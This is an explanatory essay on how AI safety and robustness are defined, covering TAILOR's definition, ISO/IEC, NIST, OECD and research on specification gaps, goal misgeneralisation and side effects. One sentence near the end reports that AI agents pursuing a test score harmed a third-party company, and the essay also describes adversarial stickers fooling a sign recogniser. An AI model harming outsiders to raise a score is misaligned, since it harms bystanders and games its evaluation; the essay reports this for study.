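# Safety and robustness of AI systems: harm, stopping, and function under harsh conditions

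## A working definition and the terms it needs

Roughly, a safe artificial intelligence (AI) system does its job without hurting anyone, and a robust one continues to do so under harsh conditions. TAILOR's *Safety and Robustness*, an entry in an online handbook of trustworthy AI, briefly defines both properties. TAILOR is a research project funded under the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme, and its members built the handbook as an encyclopedia for students, researchers and non-experts.

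On this definition, an AI system is safe to the extent that it "meets its intended functionality without producing any physical or psychological harm". Harm to human beings comes first, followed by harm to other things, material or immaterial, that people may value, "including the system itself". Safety also covers how and under what conditions the system stops operating, and the consequences of stopping. Robustness requires the system to remain safe, and to keep functioning as far as safety allows, under "harsh conditions": unanticipated errors, exceptional situations, damage (deliberate or not), manipulation and catastrophic states.

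### Taking the definition apart

TAILOR's definition requires a safe system to function. A car that never leaves the garage hurts nobody, but it does not count as safe here because it does not do what its makers and owner want from a car. Engineers more often treat harm and function separately. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 reference vocabulary by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, lists safety (no catastrophic consequences) and reliability (continuity of correct service) as separate attributes. TAILOR's wording is also unclear about how strict the standard is. "Extent" makes safety a matter of degree, while "any" requires no harm at all, a standard that no large fleet of cars is likely to meet.

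TAILOR includes the system itself among the things that may be valuable to humans. Wrecking an expensive robot is therefore a harm because somebody loses something valuable. The wording doesn't give the machine interests of its own, although the mention of the system could suggest that it does.

The clause on stopping is probably the least familiar part, and it matters most for machines that prevent harm by running. Switching off a faulty text generator has little effect, but switching off the controller of a city's traffic lights may create new dangers. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* gives developers a checklist that includes whether an operator can halt the system during its work, and whether an emergency halt is fail-safe, meaning that the system goes to a harmless condition even if it can no longer do its job. The checklist also includes whether people rely on the system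 to prevent harm, in which case any failure calls for a fail-safe mechanism and spare capacity. Two of the paper's authors, Hernández-Orallo and Martínez-Plumed, later helped to write the TAILOR entry, so the clause may well descend from that checklist. The clause covers both a service outage, which a failure causes, and a service shutdown, in which someone with authority halts the service on purpose. Avižienis and colleagues treat these as separate events.

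If safety already includes doing the job, the robustness clause cannot also make function conditional on safety. Suppose a car's cameras ice over, and it pulls onto the shoulder and parks. By the first part of the definition, the car has become less safe because it has stopped doing its job, but by the last part it has done exactly the right thing. Both parts can hold if "safety" in the robustness clause means only the absence of harm, and function comes second. The TAILOR contributors seem to have meant this, and it gives a usable order of priority.

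The harsh conditions include deliberate damage and manipulation, so robustness in this sense covers much of what engineers call security. TAILOR accepts the overlap because protecting the surroundings from a system also requires protecting the system from its surroundings. The entry is slightly inconsistent, though, because its keyword list defines robustness only as the degree to which a system functions "reliably and accurately under harsh conditions" and leaves out safety.

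### Where it came from

José Hernández-Orallo, Fernando Martínez-Plumed, Santiago Escobar and Pablo Casares adapted the TAILOR entry from *Towards an AI safety landscape*, a 2019 overview by Huáscar Espinoza and six colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo. All seven also helped organise *AISafety 2019* (2019), a workshop held that August in Macao at IJCAI, a large annual AI conference. The workshop devoted its second day to the "landscape", a planned map of the field. In their call for papers, the organisers argued that the assumptions behind traditional safety engineering are inadequate for learning systems with growing autonomy. The entry repeats this argument nearly word for word.

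*AI Safety Landscape* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2020), a set of slides on the mapping project, lists the need for more consensus on terminology as one reason for the project. At a second meeting, in February 2020, participants were still asking whether artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's) belonged on the map, whether ethics needed its own category, and why policy and governance were missing. This history probably explains why the definition is so inclusive. Its concern with intended function comes from engineering, much of its concern with stopping a machine comes from research on autonomous agents, and its concern with manipulation comes from computer security.

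### One misread sign

An automated car approaches a junction where somebody has put a few small stickers on the stop sign. The car's recognition software reports a speed limit instead, and the car drives on without stopping. The drive is hypothetical, but Kevin Eykholt and colleagues fooled a sign-recognition model this way in a 2018 paper. *Safety*, a chapter from a textbook on software with machine-learned parts, reproduces an image from that paper. The example introduces most of the vocabulary.

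The recogniser is a **model**, here a function that engineers have fitted to many labelled photographs and that turns an image into a label. The car is a **system**. Avižienis and colleagues define a system as anything that interacts with other entities, including hardware, software, people and the physical world, and call those other entities its environment. One can draw the system's boundary around the car alone, or include a human supervisor and the people who maintain the maps.

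According to the textbook chapter, "Software by itself cannot be unsafe, and neither can machine-learned models." A wrong label on a laboratory screen injures nobody by itself. Physical injury also requires a machine that the software controls, such as a car, or a person who acts on the output, such as a doctor who follows a bad suggestion about radiation dose. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), a specification for carmakers from the international standards body, likewise concerns unwanted behaviour "at the vehicle level". The chapter's claim is right for cars but a little too simple in general. If psychological harm counts, as it does for TAILOR, reading something on a screen may be enough to harm a person.

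The car's **policy** links the label to the brakes. It is the rule that determines what the system does next, given what it has observed so far. A simple policy might be to brake for a stop sign and otherwise hold the permitted speed. The car in the example follows that policy perfectly, but its trouble began at an earlier step.

Engineers describe such trouble with three terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. Avižienis and colleagues define a **failure** as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service, as when the car passes the junction without stopping. An **error** is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, here the label "speed limit" in the car's memory. A **fault** is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the error. The stickers are an external fault, but an external fault can cause an error only if the system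 already has a weakness. Here the weakness is a recogniser whose output flips after a small change to the image.

Many errors in this chain never become failures. If the car also has a map that marks the stop sign, and stops whenever camera and map disagree, the wrong label stays in memory for a second and has no effect. Whether something counts as an error or a failure also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. The wrong label is a failure of the recogniser, whose whole service is to return correct labels, but only an error within the car. People who argue over whether "the AI failed" are sometimes drawing the boundary in different places.

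The word "adjudged" also matters because identifying a fault can require judgment. With ordinary software, an investigator can often point to a faulty line of code. A learned model may have no such line, so the investigator has to choose between the stickers, the shortage of defaced signs in the training photographs, and the decision to rely on one camera. ISO's specification uses the term "output insufficiencies", which seems to suit cases like this, where nothing has broken but the output is still not good enough.

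A **hazard** is a condition of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm. The car is in a hazardous condition as soon as it nears the junction at speed with no stop planned while other traffic may cross. An **accident** is an unplanned event that causes harm, in this case the collision. On most days the road is empty and the hazard goes unnoticed, so a short period without accidents is little evidence of safety.

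**Risk** combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, breaks the likelihood into exposure to a hazardous situation, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a car meets 10,000 stop signs a year and misreads one in a thousand, so that it is exposed ten times. Suppose another vehicle is crossing on one occasion in fifty, and that half of those encounters are beyond rescue by emergency braking or a swerve. Then

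10,000 × 0.001 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.1 collisions a year,

or one in ten years of driving. For a fleet of 10,000 such cars it is a thousand collisions a year. Better recognition would lower the figure, and so would better emergency braking with the recogniser left as it is. This is why the textbook chapter treats models as unreliable components around which engineers can still build a safe system.

The multiplication uses the average chance of each step, which assumes that misreadings are spread evenly over the year. If they cluster in fog, when the other driver also sees least, the true figure is higher. The textbook chapter defines risk as likelihood times severity, often stated no more precisely than "unlikely" and "very severe". ISO/IEC define it only as a "combination" of the two, which leaves room for the view that one death is worse than any number of dented doors.

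A more elaborate policy would not obey labels outright. It would weigh them. A **utility** function gives every outcome a number, higher for better, and the **expected utility** of an action is the average of those numbers weighted by the probability of each outcome:

EU(action) = Σ P(state) × U(action, state).

Suppose braking has a utility of −1 because of the delay, whatever the sign is. Driving on has a utility of 0 if the sign is a speed limit and −1,000 if it is a stop sign. If the recogniser gives a 2% chance of a stop sign, driving on has an expected utility of 0.02 × −1,000 = −20, so the car brakes even though it rates a speed limit as far more likely. It brakes whenever the chance of a stop sign is above one in a thousand. However, TAILOR notes that altered inputs can produce wrong answers with extremely high confidence. If the stickers push the reported chance down to one in ten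 thousand, driving on has an expected utility of −0.1, compared with −1 for braking, and the car drives through the junction even though its arithmetic is correct.

If a utility function counted only harms, expected utility with its sign reversed would be risk in the sense of likelihood times severity. A real utility function also has to reward reaching the destination, and its designer can leave things out. TAILOR's entry describes the result as negative side effects and explains that much of what a system should not do is common sense that nobody writes down, which is even harder to express in a function to be optimised. If a car's utility function covers only travel time and collisions, for example, frightening a cyclist does not lower its utility.

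**Distribution shift** is a difference between the data on which engineers trained a model and the data that the model meets in use. Unlike the stickers, it can arise without an attacker. A recogniser trained on photographs taken in dry daylight may have to work in snow, or in a country where the signs are drawn differently. Sometimes the images stay the same but their meaning changes, as when a road authority alters the rule behind a familiar sign. TAILOR attributes the problem to most models being frozen before release, so that their parameters stay fixed while the world changes. The shift can make the model's reported probabilities wrong as well as its labels, and the safety margin in the previous calculation then no longer applies to the conditions in which the car is driving.

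If the car at the junction brakes late and knocks a cyclist over at walking pace, TAILOR's definition does not settle whether it has harmed her, or how badly. That depends on whether we compare the outcome with no collision, with what a human driver would have done at that corner, or with some worse crash that the late braking prevented. The car's intended function is also unclear, since the passenger wants to arrive, the manufacturer has written a specification and the town has put up a sign. Avižienis and colleagues count it as a failure when a service complies with a specification that described the function badly, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a research agenda, separates defining a system's purpose from verifying that it works as specified. Neither distinction settles whose purpose counts. The definition also does not specify what state the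 car should reach if it gives up, so stopping on a level crossing counts as ceasing operation just as stopping on the shoulder does. The "harsh conditions" have no clear limit either. Fog and stickers surely belong, but because the list includes catastrophic states, one could also demand that the car keep its passengers unhurt through an earthquake. Until somebody answers the textbook chapter's question, "Robust against what?", there is nothing definite to test.

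## What it means to call an AI system safe

Writers on AI safety use "safe" in at least five senses, and a system can be safe in one and unsafe in another. A hypothetical example with invented numbers illustrates the differences. A hospital network buys software that reads head scans at night and flags those that show bleeding in the brain.

Each year the network scans 1,000 patients who have such a bleed, 950 adults and 50 children. The night doctors used to miss one bleed in ten, and half of the patients they missed suffered permanent injury, or 50 patients a year. The software misses only 4% of bleeds in adults, which leads to 38 missed bleeds and 19 injuries. Nobody knows how well it reads children's scans, because the developers trained and tested it almost entirely on adults. If it reads them equally well, one child a year is injured and the total is 20. If it misses every child's bleed,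 25 children are injured and the total is 44. The regulator has set a limit of 30. The disease itself causes these injuries, so whether a missed bleed counts as harm by whoever reads the scan depends on the baseline. This example assumes that it does.

### No harm, or no intolerable risk

TAILOR's definition, read literally, rules out any harm. The scan reader does not meet it, since even the best case leaves 20 people injured, and the night doctors did not meet it either. ISO/IEC reject this reading because every product carries some risk. They write that the public often misunderstands "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. They advise drafters of standards to avoid the adjective where it adds nothing, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", so that nobody takes the label as a guarantee against harm.

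ISO/IEC define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". A tolerable risk is one "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society", and they treat "acceptable" as a synonym for "tolerable". The first edition of the same guide used the wording "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". Habli (2024), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, proposes nearly the same definition for AI: "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". He also gives a variant that replaces "freedom" with "protection", to emphasize that somebody has to keep adjusting the safeguards as conditions change.

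By this standard, the scan reader is safe on the best estimate, which is 20 injuries against a limit of 30. It stays within the limit as long as it misses no more than 44% of the bleeds in children (22 missed, 11 injured), so the regulator has to ask how sure the developers are that it will. Habli says that freedom from unacceptable risk is rarely certain, so people should state how confident they are in it. He recommends a **safety case**, a structured argument that sets out the evidence and assumptions for others to challenge. A good safety case for the scan reader would make clear that no evidence supports the assumption that children's scans are similar enough to adults'.

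ISO/IEC's explanation of "safe" is less helpful on this point, because it covers only protection from "recognized hazards". If nobody had noticed that the training data lacked children, the scan reader would have counted as safe. That seems a serious gap for learned models, whose flaws are often hard to find before they cause trouble.

### Not knowing the risk

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) defines safety as "the reduction or minimization of risk and uncertainty of harmful events." Risk here is the expected harm when we know the probabilities. Uncertainty here means **epistemic uncertainty**, where we don't know the probabilities, or know them only in part, because we lack information that someone could in principle collect. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) develops the definition further and credits it to earlier work on engineering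 safety by Moeller and colleagues.

The proposal responds to the way engineers usually train a model, which is to minimise its average error over a set of examples. That average contains no information about patients who are missing from the examples. Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest borrowing the idea of a safety margin. Let θ stand for whatever is unknown, in this case the share of children's bleeds that the software misses. Let R(h, θ) be the risk of an arrangement h for a given θ, and R*(θ) the lowest risk that somebody who knew θ could achieve. The designer then picks the arrangement that minimises

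max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R*(θ)],

which is the most that ignorance could cost.

Suppose the hospitals can either have the software read everybody's scans or have doctors go back to reading the children's. The first option results in 20 injuries in the best case and 44 in the worst. The second results in 21.5 in both cases (19 adults and an average of 2.5 children). Using the software for everybody could therefore result in 22.5 more injuries than the alternative, while having doctors read the children's scans could result in at most 1.5 more, so the second option is the better choice under the formula.

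A weighted average can favour the software. Someone who is 95% sure that it works as well on children as on adults, and assigns the other 5% to the worst case, expects 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 44 = 21.2 injuries, slightly fewer than 21.5. Varshney and Alemzadeh acknowledge that some decision theorists would assign a probability to everything, but they treat risk and uncertainty separately. That seems right in this example, because no test supports the 95% figure.

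So on Varshney's definition, the scan reader is less safe than its expected injuries suggest, and much safer with a rule that sends children's scans to a doctor. Because "minimization" has no stopping point, the definition does not determine whether the scan reader is safe or unsafe, and anyone who needs a yes or a no has to use a limit from another source.

Varshney counts an unwanted outcome as a harm only if it is severe enough, so he treats medical diagnosis, loans and prison sentences as safety issues but not the ranking of news stories. Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond give a reason to doubt this threshold in *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, which grew out of a January 2023 workshop at Northwestern University's CASMI centre. One person who feels worse about their body after scrolling through a social media feed has suffered little, but a feed that does this to millions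 of people every day may be catastrophic. Varshney could reply that severity can also be judged across a set of events, but he doesn't apply this idea to news or feeds.

### Less harm than before

Einarsson and colleagues list several possible meanings of "safe" for AI but adopt none of them. A system might be safe if it causes no harm, if it does more good than harm, if it causes less harm than the system it replaces, or even if it could cause less harm in future.

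Compared with the night doctors, the scan reader counts as safe whatever the truth about children, because even 44 injuries is fewer than 50. It would count as safe even if ten times as many children were injured as before, because the total does not show who is harmed. The comparison also depends on how bad the old system was. If the hospitals had been using older software that missed 30% of bleeds, a replacement that missed 20% would pass easily. The looser test of future potential would allow almost any prototype.

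The comparison still matters because if the regulator refuses the scan reader on the grounds that injuring 20 people a year is too many, 50 people a year will continue to be injured.

Einarsson and colleagues point out that a growing fleet of automated cars does more total harm even if its accident rate stays constant. A fair comparison with human drivers would use the same number of miles for both, but a limit on total injuries, like the regulator's 30, becomes harder to meet with each car or hospital added.

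### The hospital as the system

All of these calculations are about the software's errors. Dobbe (2022) argues in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that this is too narrow. He draws on the engineer Nancy Leveson, who sees safety as an **emergent** property, meaning that it arises from technical parts, people and institutions together and no part has it alone. One lesson he takes from her is that "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety."

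Suppose two hospitals in the network use the same model. One has dismissed a night doctor since the software arrived, and the remaining doctor opens only the flagged scans. In the other, a doctor still reads every scan within the hour, and the software only sets the order. A bleed that the software misses goes untreated in the first hospital and is treated a little later in the second. On Leveson's view, only the second hospital has a claim to be safe.

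Leveson wants designers to look for hazards among the system states they have some control over. "A scan has waited more than an hour unread" would be a good candidate, because the hospital controls the queue but not how fast a patient bleeds. The hazard then becomes a constraint (no scan waits more than an hour, whatever its label), and the hospital has to decide who enforces it. According to Dobbe, whoever controls a process needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, a means of acting on the process, feedback from it and a model of how it works. A hospital that never rechecks unflagged scans lacks the feedback and might go years without learning about the children.

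Dobbe's example is a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing the highway. US accident investigators found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a crossing truck, and that the design let the driver stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe suggests either making such trucks detectable or limiting the vision system to situations where its errors can't create a hazard.

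Habli also calls safety a "whole system property", so his view fits fairly well with Leveson's. Her approach concerns where to look for risk, which his definition can then help judge as acceptable or too high. Dobbe is wary of probabilities and prefers constraints. I doubt that constraints are enough, since no hospital will keep every scan under an hour every night of the year, and somebody still has to decide how many lapses are tolerable.

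### Acceptable to whom?

The regulator's limit of 30 obscures a conflict between the interests of different groups. Adults benefit greatly from the scan reader, children may be worse off, and the hospital that dismissed a doctor saves a salary. Varshney describes a similar conflict over loans, where the applicant wants approval, the lender wants repayment and society wants no discrimination. The usual way of training a model reflects only the lender's interest.

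Habli raises the problem himself and adds a second question, "given what else". He proposes that the people affected, or representatives they trust, such as regulators, take part in the decision, consider the benefits and the different kinds of risk, and ask whether the distribution is fair. ISO/IEC's guide lists factors to weigh, including society's values, what is achievable, suitability for purpose and cost. The IEC, in a vocabulary entry on energy storage, advises defining intolerable risk "case by case". None of these approaches settles what to do if the children's parents and the adult patients disagree.

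Comparing groups' risks can expose an unfair distribution of harm, but a limit on the ratio between them is a poor definition of an acceptable one. Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest that a protected group's risk of harm should be at most 5/4 of everybody else's. With the scan reader, the risk of injury is 2% for adults with a bleed and between 2% and 50% for children with one. If doctors read the children's scans instead, the children's risk is 5%, the same as before the hospitals bought the software. That is two and a half times the adults' risk, so it breaks the rule. The hospitals could comply by giving adults worse care, which would help no one.

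The risk people accept also varies between technologies and over time. Varshney and Alemzadeh contrast hundreds of thousands of road deaths a year with tens of deaths in commercial aviation, and take the difference as evidence that public acceptance is subjective. ISO/IEC say the tolerable level of risk should be reviewed whenever new technology makes improvement affordable, so a machine that was considered safe can later be considered unsafe even if it hasn't changed.

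The question matters most when the people at risk have no say. Dobbe describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell into debt and lost their homes. He argues that a proper model of the process would have included the effect of a false accusation on a family's finances and health. An error rate that seems tolerable to a fraud office may be ruinous for the families it wrongly accuses. This does not refute the definition, but anyone who calls a system safe in this sense should also say who accepted the risk and who bears it.

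### The system that never runs

The hospitals could eliminate the software's own errors by shutting it off permanently. If that would make it perfectly safe, the definition of safety seems to reward uselessness.

TAILOR's definition avoids this objection by requiring a safe system to do its job. The drawback is that "unsafe" then covers both dangerous machines and useless ones. Under Habli's wording, a system that nobody uses is trivially safe. One can accept that result and treat usefulness as a separate virtue, as engineers often do. The ISO/IEC definition takes function into account differently, because the demands on a product help determine how much risk is tolerable. For example, people accept the risk of a speeding ambulance because it has to arrive quickly.

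Varshney's definition is more open to the objection that a system could count as safe just by being switched off, because it calls for minimising risk and uncertainty without weighing them against usefulness. The "reject option" he recommends, in which a model declines to answer when it is unsure and passes the case to a person, has the same problem. A model that reads medical scans would never make a mistake if it declined every scan. Varshney and Alemzadeh restrict human intervention to settings with enough time for it, but it also requires a doctor who is free to take over.

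Unplugging the reader is no improvement on the old system, since at best the doctors return and the total goes back to 50 injuries. On Leveson's view, an unplugged reader is one idle part of a hospital where scans are still waiting. The objection is therefore strong against definitions that count only the machine's own errors, but weak against definitions that count what happens to the patients.

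### Safety as a field of research

"AI safety" is also the name of a research field, and people disagree about what the field covers too. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* as a search for technical solutions, and leaves out how to train operators or fit a system into existing networks. Dobbe would object to that omission. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for a much broader "Safety Conception", under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms" from the development and deployment of AI systems.

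Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect many researchers to say they agree with this, but find that researchers often follow narrower ideas in practice. One is the "Catastrophic Conception", on which the field is mainly about catastrophic risks from future systems. Another is the "Engineering Conception", on which work belongs to the field only if it uses the methods of safety engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini choose between these conceptions by **conceptual engineering**, which means asking what a term should mean, given what we need it for. They want a concept that explains why the field's typical projects belong together and that helps reduce harm.

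They argue that most technical work in the field consists of experiments on existing models and has no special link to catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because of the text in its training data. The Engineering Conception leaves out a central part of the field, the philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power. Defining the field by the aim of preventing harm includes all of this work. A broader definition would include projects with no common aim.

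For the second purpose, they imagine three research communities, each organised around one of the conceptions. Only the community organised around the Safety Conception chooses projects and experts purely by how much they are likely to reduce harm. The other two exclude some useful work in advance. The Catastrophic Conception also favours researchers who already believe that lessons from today's models will carry over to future ones, and it may let companies talk about safety while they resist effective regulation.

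Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer two objections to the Safety Conception. The first is that it is so broad as to be trivial. They reply that it excludes plenty of research on the ethics of AI, such as work on legitimate power, on justice for people whom AI has harmed, or on systems that help people flourish. The second is that a broad field would neglect catastrophes. They reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it did the most to reduce harm. They suspect that it would not do the most, but give no estimate.

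The argument about what unites the field is persuasive, but the one about reducing harm is weaker because it depends on researchers being able to judge fairly well which projects will prevent the most harm. If people tend to underrate rare disasters, a rule that reserves money for preventing them could do better than judging each project on its merits. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's claim that any other way of setting priorities would probably do worse is therefore too strong.

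Their conception classifies research projects and sets no standard for systems, so we cannot use it to decide whether the scan reader is safe. It does support their advice that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. An engineer who calls the children's scans a distribution shift and a fairness researcher who calls them an unequal burden would be working on the same problem.

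### The OECD and NIST wordings

Governments and companies also work from official definitions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, includes *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* in its AI principles. NIST, the US standards institute, defines "safe" in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary framework for managing AI risk. It takes the definition from a 2022 ISO/IEC specification.

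| | OECD | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No "unreasonable safety and/or security risks" | No state that endangers "human life, health, property, or the environment" |
| Conditions | Normal use, "foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions" | "Defined conditions" |
| Doing the job | Part of the same principle: systems should "function appropriately" | A separate characteristic, "valid and reliable" |
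| Intervention | People can override, repair or decommission a system that risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways | People can shut down, modify or intervene in a system that departs from its "intended or expected functionality" |
| Who sets the limit | Existing law, with governments and stakeholders deciding how far it applies to AI | Human judgment, according to context |

The OECD's standard is lenient about outcomes and strict about conditions, while NIST's is roughly the reverse. The OECD's word "unreasonable" leaves room for some injuries, whereas NIST's standard has no such qualifier and, read literally, comes close to requiring no danger at all. But NIST's requirement applies only under "defined conditions". If the developers define those conditions as scans of adults, the requirement doesn't cover the children. The OECD's standard still would, because anyone could foresee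 that a general hospital would scan children.

The two also differ in scope. The OECD includes measures to protect the integrity of information under the same principle, which is closer to Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad view of harm. NIST treats privacy and harmful bias as characteristics separate from safety. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is being revised, after the White House instructed the institute in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. The framework's definition of "safe" doesn't mention any of these topics.

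Whether NIST's condition for stepping in is met also depends on whose intentions count. Missing a bleed in a child, for example, may go against what the hospitals wanted but not against what the developers specified.

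## Intended function and its limits

The hospitals that bought the scan reader wanted software that finds bleeding in anybody's brain. The developers specified a narrower goal, which was a low average error on a set of labelled scans, nearly all of them from adults. Training produced a model that responds to some pattern in those scans, and nobody knows exactly which. What the software does with a child's scan at three in the morning also depends on the scanner, the patient and the doctor on duty. The intended function is only what the hospitals wanted, and harm can arise when the specification differs from it, when the model learns something other than what was specified, or when the software behaves differently in use than it did in training.

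Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini drew a similar distinction in the first post on DeepMind's safety blog, which was announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018). Analytics India Magazine summarised the "ideal specification" as the designers' wishes, the "design specification" as the blueprint they build from, and the "revealed specification" as the behaviour that results. The gap is older than AI. In *AI and safety*, a mailing-list post, the York safety engineer Alexander (2018) remarked that it affects all kinds of engineering and that machine learning only adds new ways to produce it.

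### Three gaps

The easiest gap to see is between what people want a system to do and what they specify. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh describes getting stuck in San Francisco behind self-driving cars that had stalled in the street. Programmers had told the cars to avoid contact with moving objects, and the cars had stopped for something like a plastic bag in the wind. Habli calls this gap "under-specificity" and thinks it is a particular problem for regulators and engineers, who need concrete safety requirements to test a system against.

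A model can learn the wrong thing even when its specification is correct. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, studied a simulated agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a second bot always took the right route, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers swapped in a bot that always took a wrong route, the agent kept following and received repeated negative rewards, although it could observe them. The reward was correct throughout, since it only ever favoured the right order. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a simpler case, in which a video game agent earned reward only for picking up a coin but learned to run to the end of the level, which had nearly always meant getting the coin in training.

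Shah and colleagues call this **goal misgeneralisation**. A model shows it if, in a new setting, it keeps the skills for the intended task but its behaviour fits a different task. Their definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal or desire anything. It also excludes cases where the model loses those skills, as when the researchers turned the agent's view upside down and it got stuck near the top of the map. Getting stuck would normally do little or no harm. Following the wrong bot did much more harm because the agent could still navigate well.

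The last gap lies between what a system has learned and what it does in use. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down every tree in most of its worlds, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralisation too, but here the agent's own success changed its surroundings until chopping as fast as possible became harmful.

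### Reliable and harmful, unreliable and harmless

In TAILOR's entry on reliability, a reliable system behaves "exactly as its designers intended and anticipated" and adheres to its specifications. The entry treats these as one property, but a system can meet its specifications without behaving as its designers intended. MCAS, an automatic function on Boeing's 737 MAX, pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too steeply upwards. On two flights the sensor was wrong, MCAS responded as specified, and everyone on board died. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, trace the crashes to the requirements, which did not address how likely or hazardous a single-sensor fault would be, so implementing them more faithfully would not have helped.

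An unreliable system can be harmless. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a large language model, to do arithmetic by giving it ten example dialogues that included questions to the user about the values of two unknowns. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it output "What's 6?" and produced the right answer only after the user replied. The user loses a few seconds, but that delay might matter in a program that calculates drug doses for an emergency room.

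Making a system more reliable can make it less safe. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines small language models that work as agents, carrying out tasks by calling other software, and finds that they tend to repeat a call that has just failed. Suppressing the repeats makes an agent more persistent. The paper warns that an agent that keeps trying new calls may do more damage than one that gets stuck, at least where its actions have lasting effects. TAILOR suggests that reliability can establish confidence in a system's safety, but this is true only if the specification already rules out the harm.

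### Should safety include doing the job?

One reason to include function in safety is that a system that never runs would otherwise count as perfectly safe. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) allows for this in a set of small grid-based test worlds. The agent receives a visible reward, while a hidden performance score represents what the researchers want, covering both the task and its safe completion. An agent that does nothing is safe in these worlds, but it can score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely. That is reasonable for a measure of overall quality but would be odd for a measure of safety, because an agent that broke something on its way could outrank one that broke nothing.

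*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues against equating safety with intended function. In safety engineering, requirements describe what the people responsible want from a system, while safety concerns the harm the system may do to others, including harm that arises because it meets its requirements. Khlaaf classes "value alignment", the effort to make an AI system's goals match human values, as another kind of requirement. In her view, treating alignment as safety has allowed developers to "abdicate safety" by showing only that a system does what they intended, when even a system with a well-meant purpose needs a risk assessment.

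Khlaaf's objection refutes the claim that a system is safe *because* it does what people want. TAILOR doesn't claim that, since its definition requires both function and the absence of harm. But the definition also makes safety a matter of "extent", so a large gain in function might seem to make up for an injury. It is better to record function and harm separately, and to count a loss of function as a safety problem only where it would hurt somebody, as when a smoke alarm fails to sound in a fire but not when a music recommender breaks.

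### What an objective leaves out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to carry a box across a room with a vase in its way. If the designer rewards only the delivery of the box, the robot will probably knock over the vase. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every kind of damage in advance. An objective that covers only one aspect of the surroundings implicitly expresses indifference to everything else, so the robot earns more reward by causing any damage that helps the task even slightly. Amodei and colleagues expect such side effects to be bad on average, because the existing state of a room often reflects what people want, as when somebody has chosen where to put a vase.

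Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). One of their examples is a social media feed whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. All four compete for users' limited attention, which is modelled by capping the sum of their squares at 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder and more costly, and well-being is extremely difficult. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. Suppose all four start at 5 and none can fall below zero. The optimiser will raise revenue and engagement quality to about 7.1 each and push diversity and well-being to zero. Its score rises from 10 to about 14.1, while the total the designers care about falls from 20 to about 14.1.

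The proof is that, as long as any diversity is left, the optimiser can raise its score by giving up a little of it and turning the freed attention into revenue. So if the process settles, every omitted item ends at its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that this need not be bad in itself, because the minimum may be tolerable. Their second theorem gives the condition for unlimited loss. Roughly, if gains elsewhere cannot make up for an unlimited fall in one item, and some omitted item can fall far enough, optimisation will push the total below any given level.

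The theorems assume that the optimiser continues until it can improve its objective no further. In a simulated run that began with high diversity and well-being, the designers' total utility rose before it fell, so a weaker optimiser, or one stopped early, would have left them better off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that updating the objective as conditions change can avoid the loss.

An AI system may harm a party that has nothing to do with its task. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents harmed the AI company Hugging Face while pursuing a test score, as the evaluation group METR reported that August.

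### A penalty that changes the route

Instead of listing every vase, a designer can penalise disruption in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, replace the task reward r at each step with

r − β × d,

where d measures how far the world has departed from a baseline state and β sets how heavily that counts.

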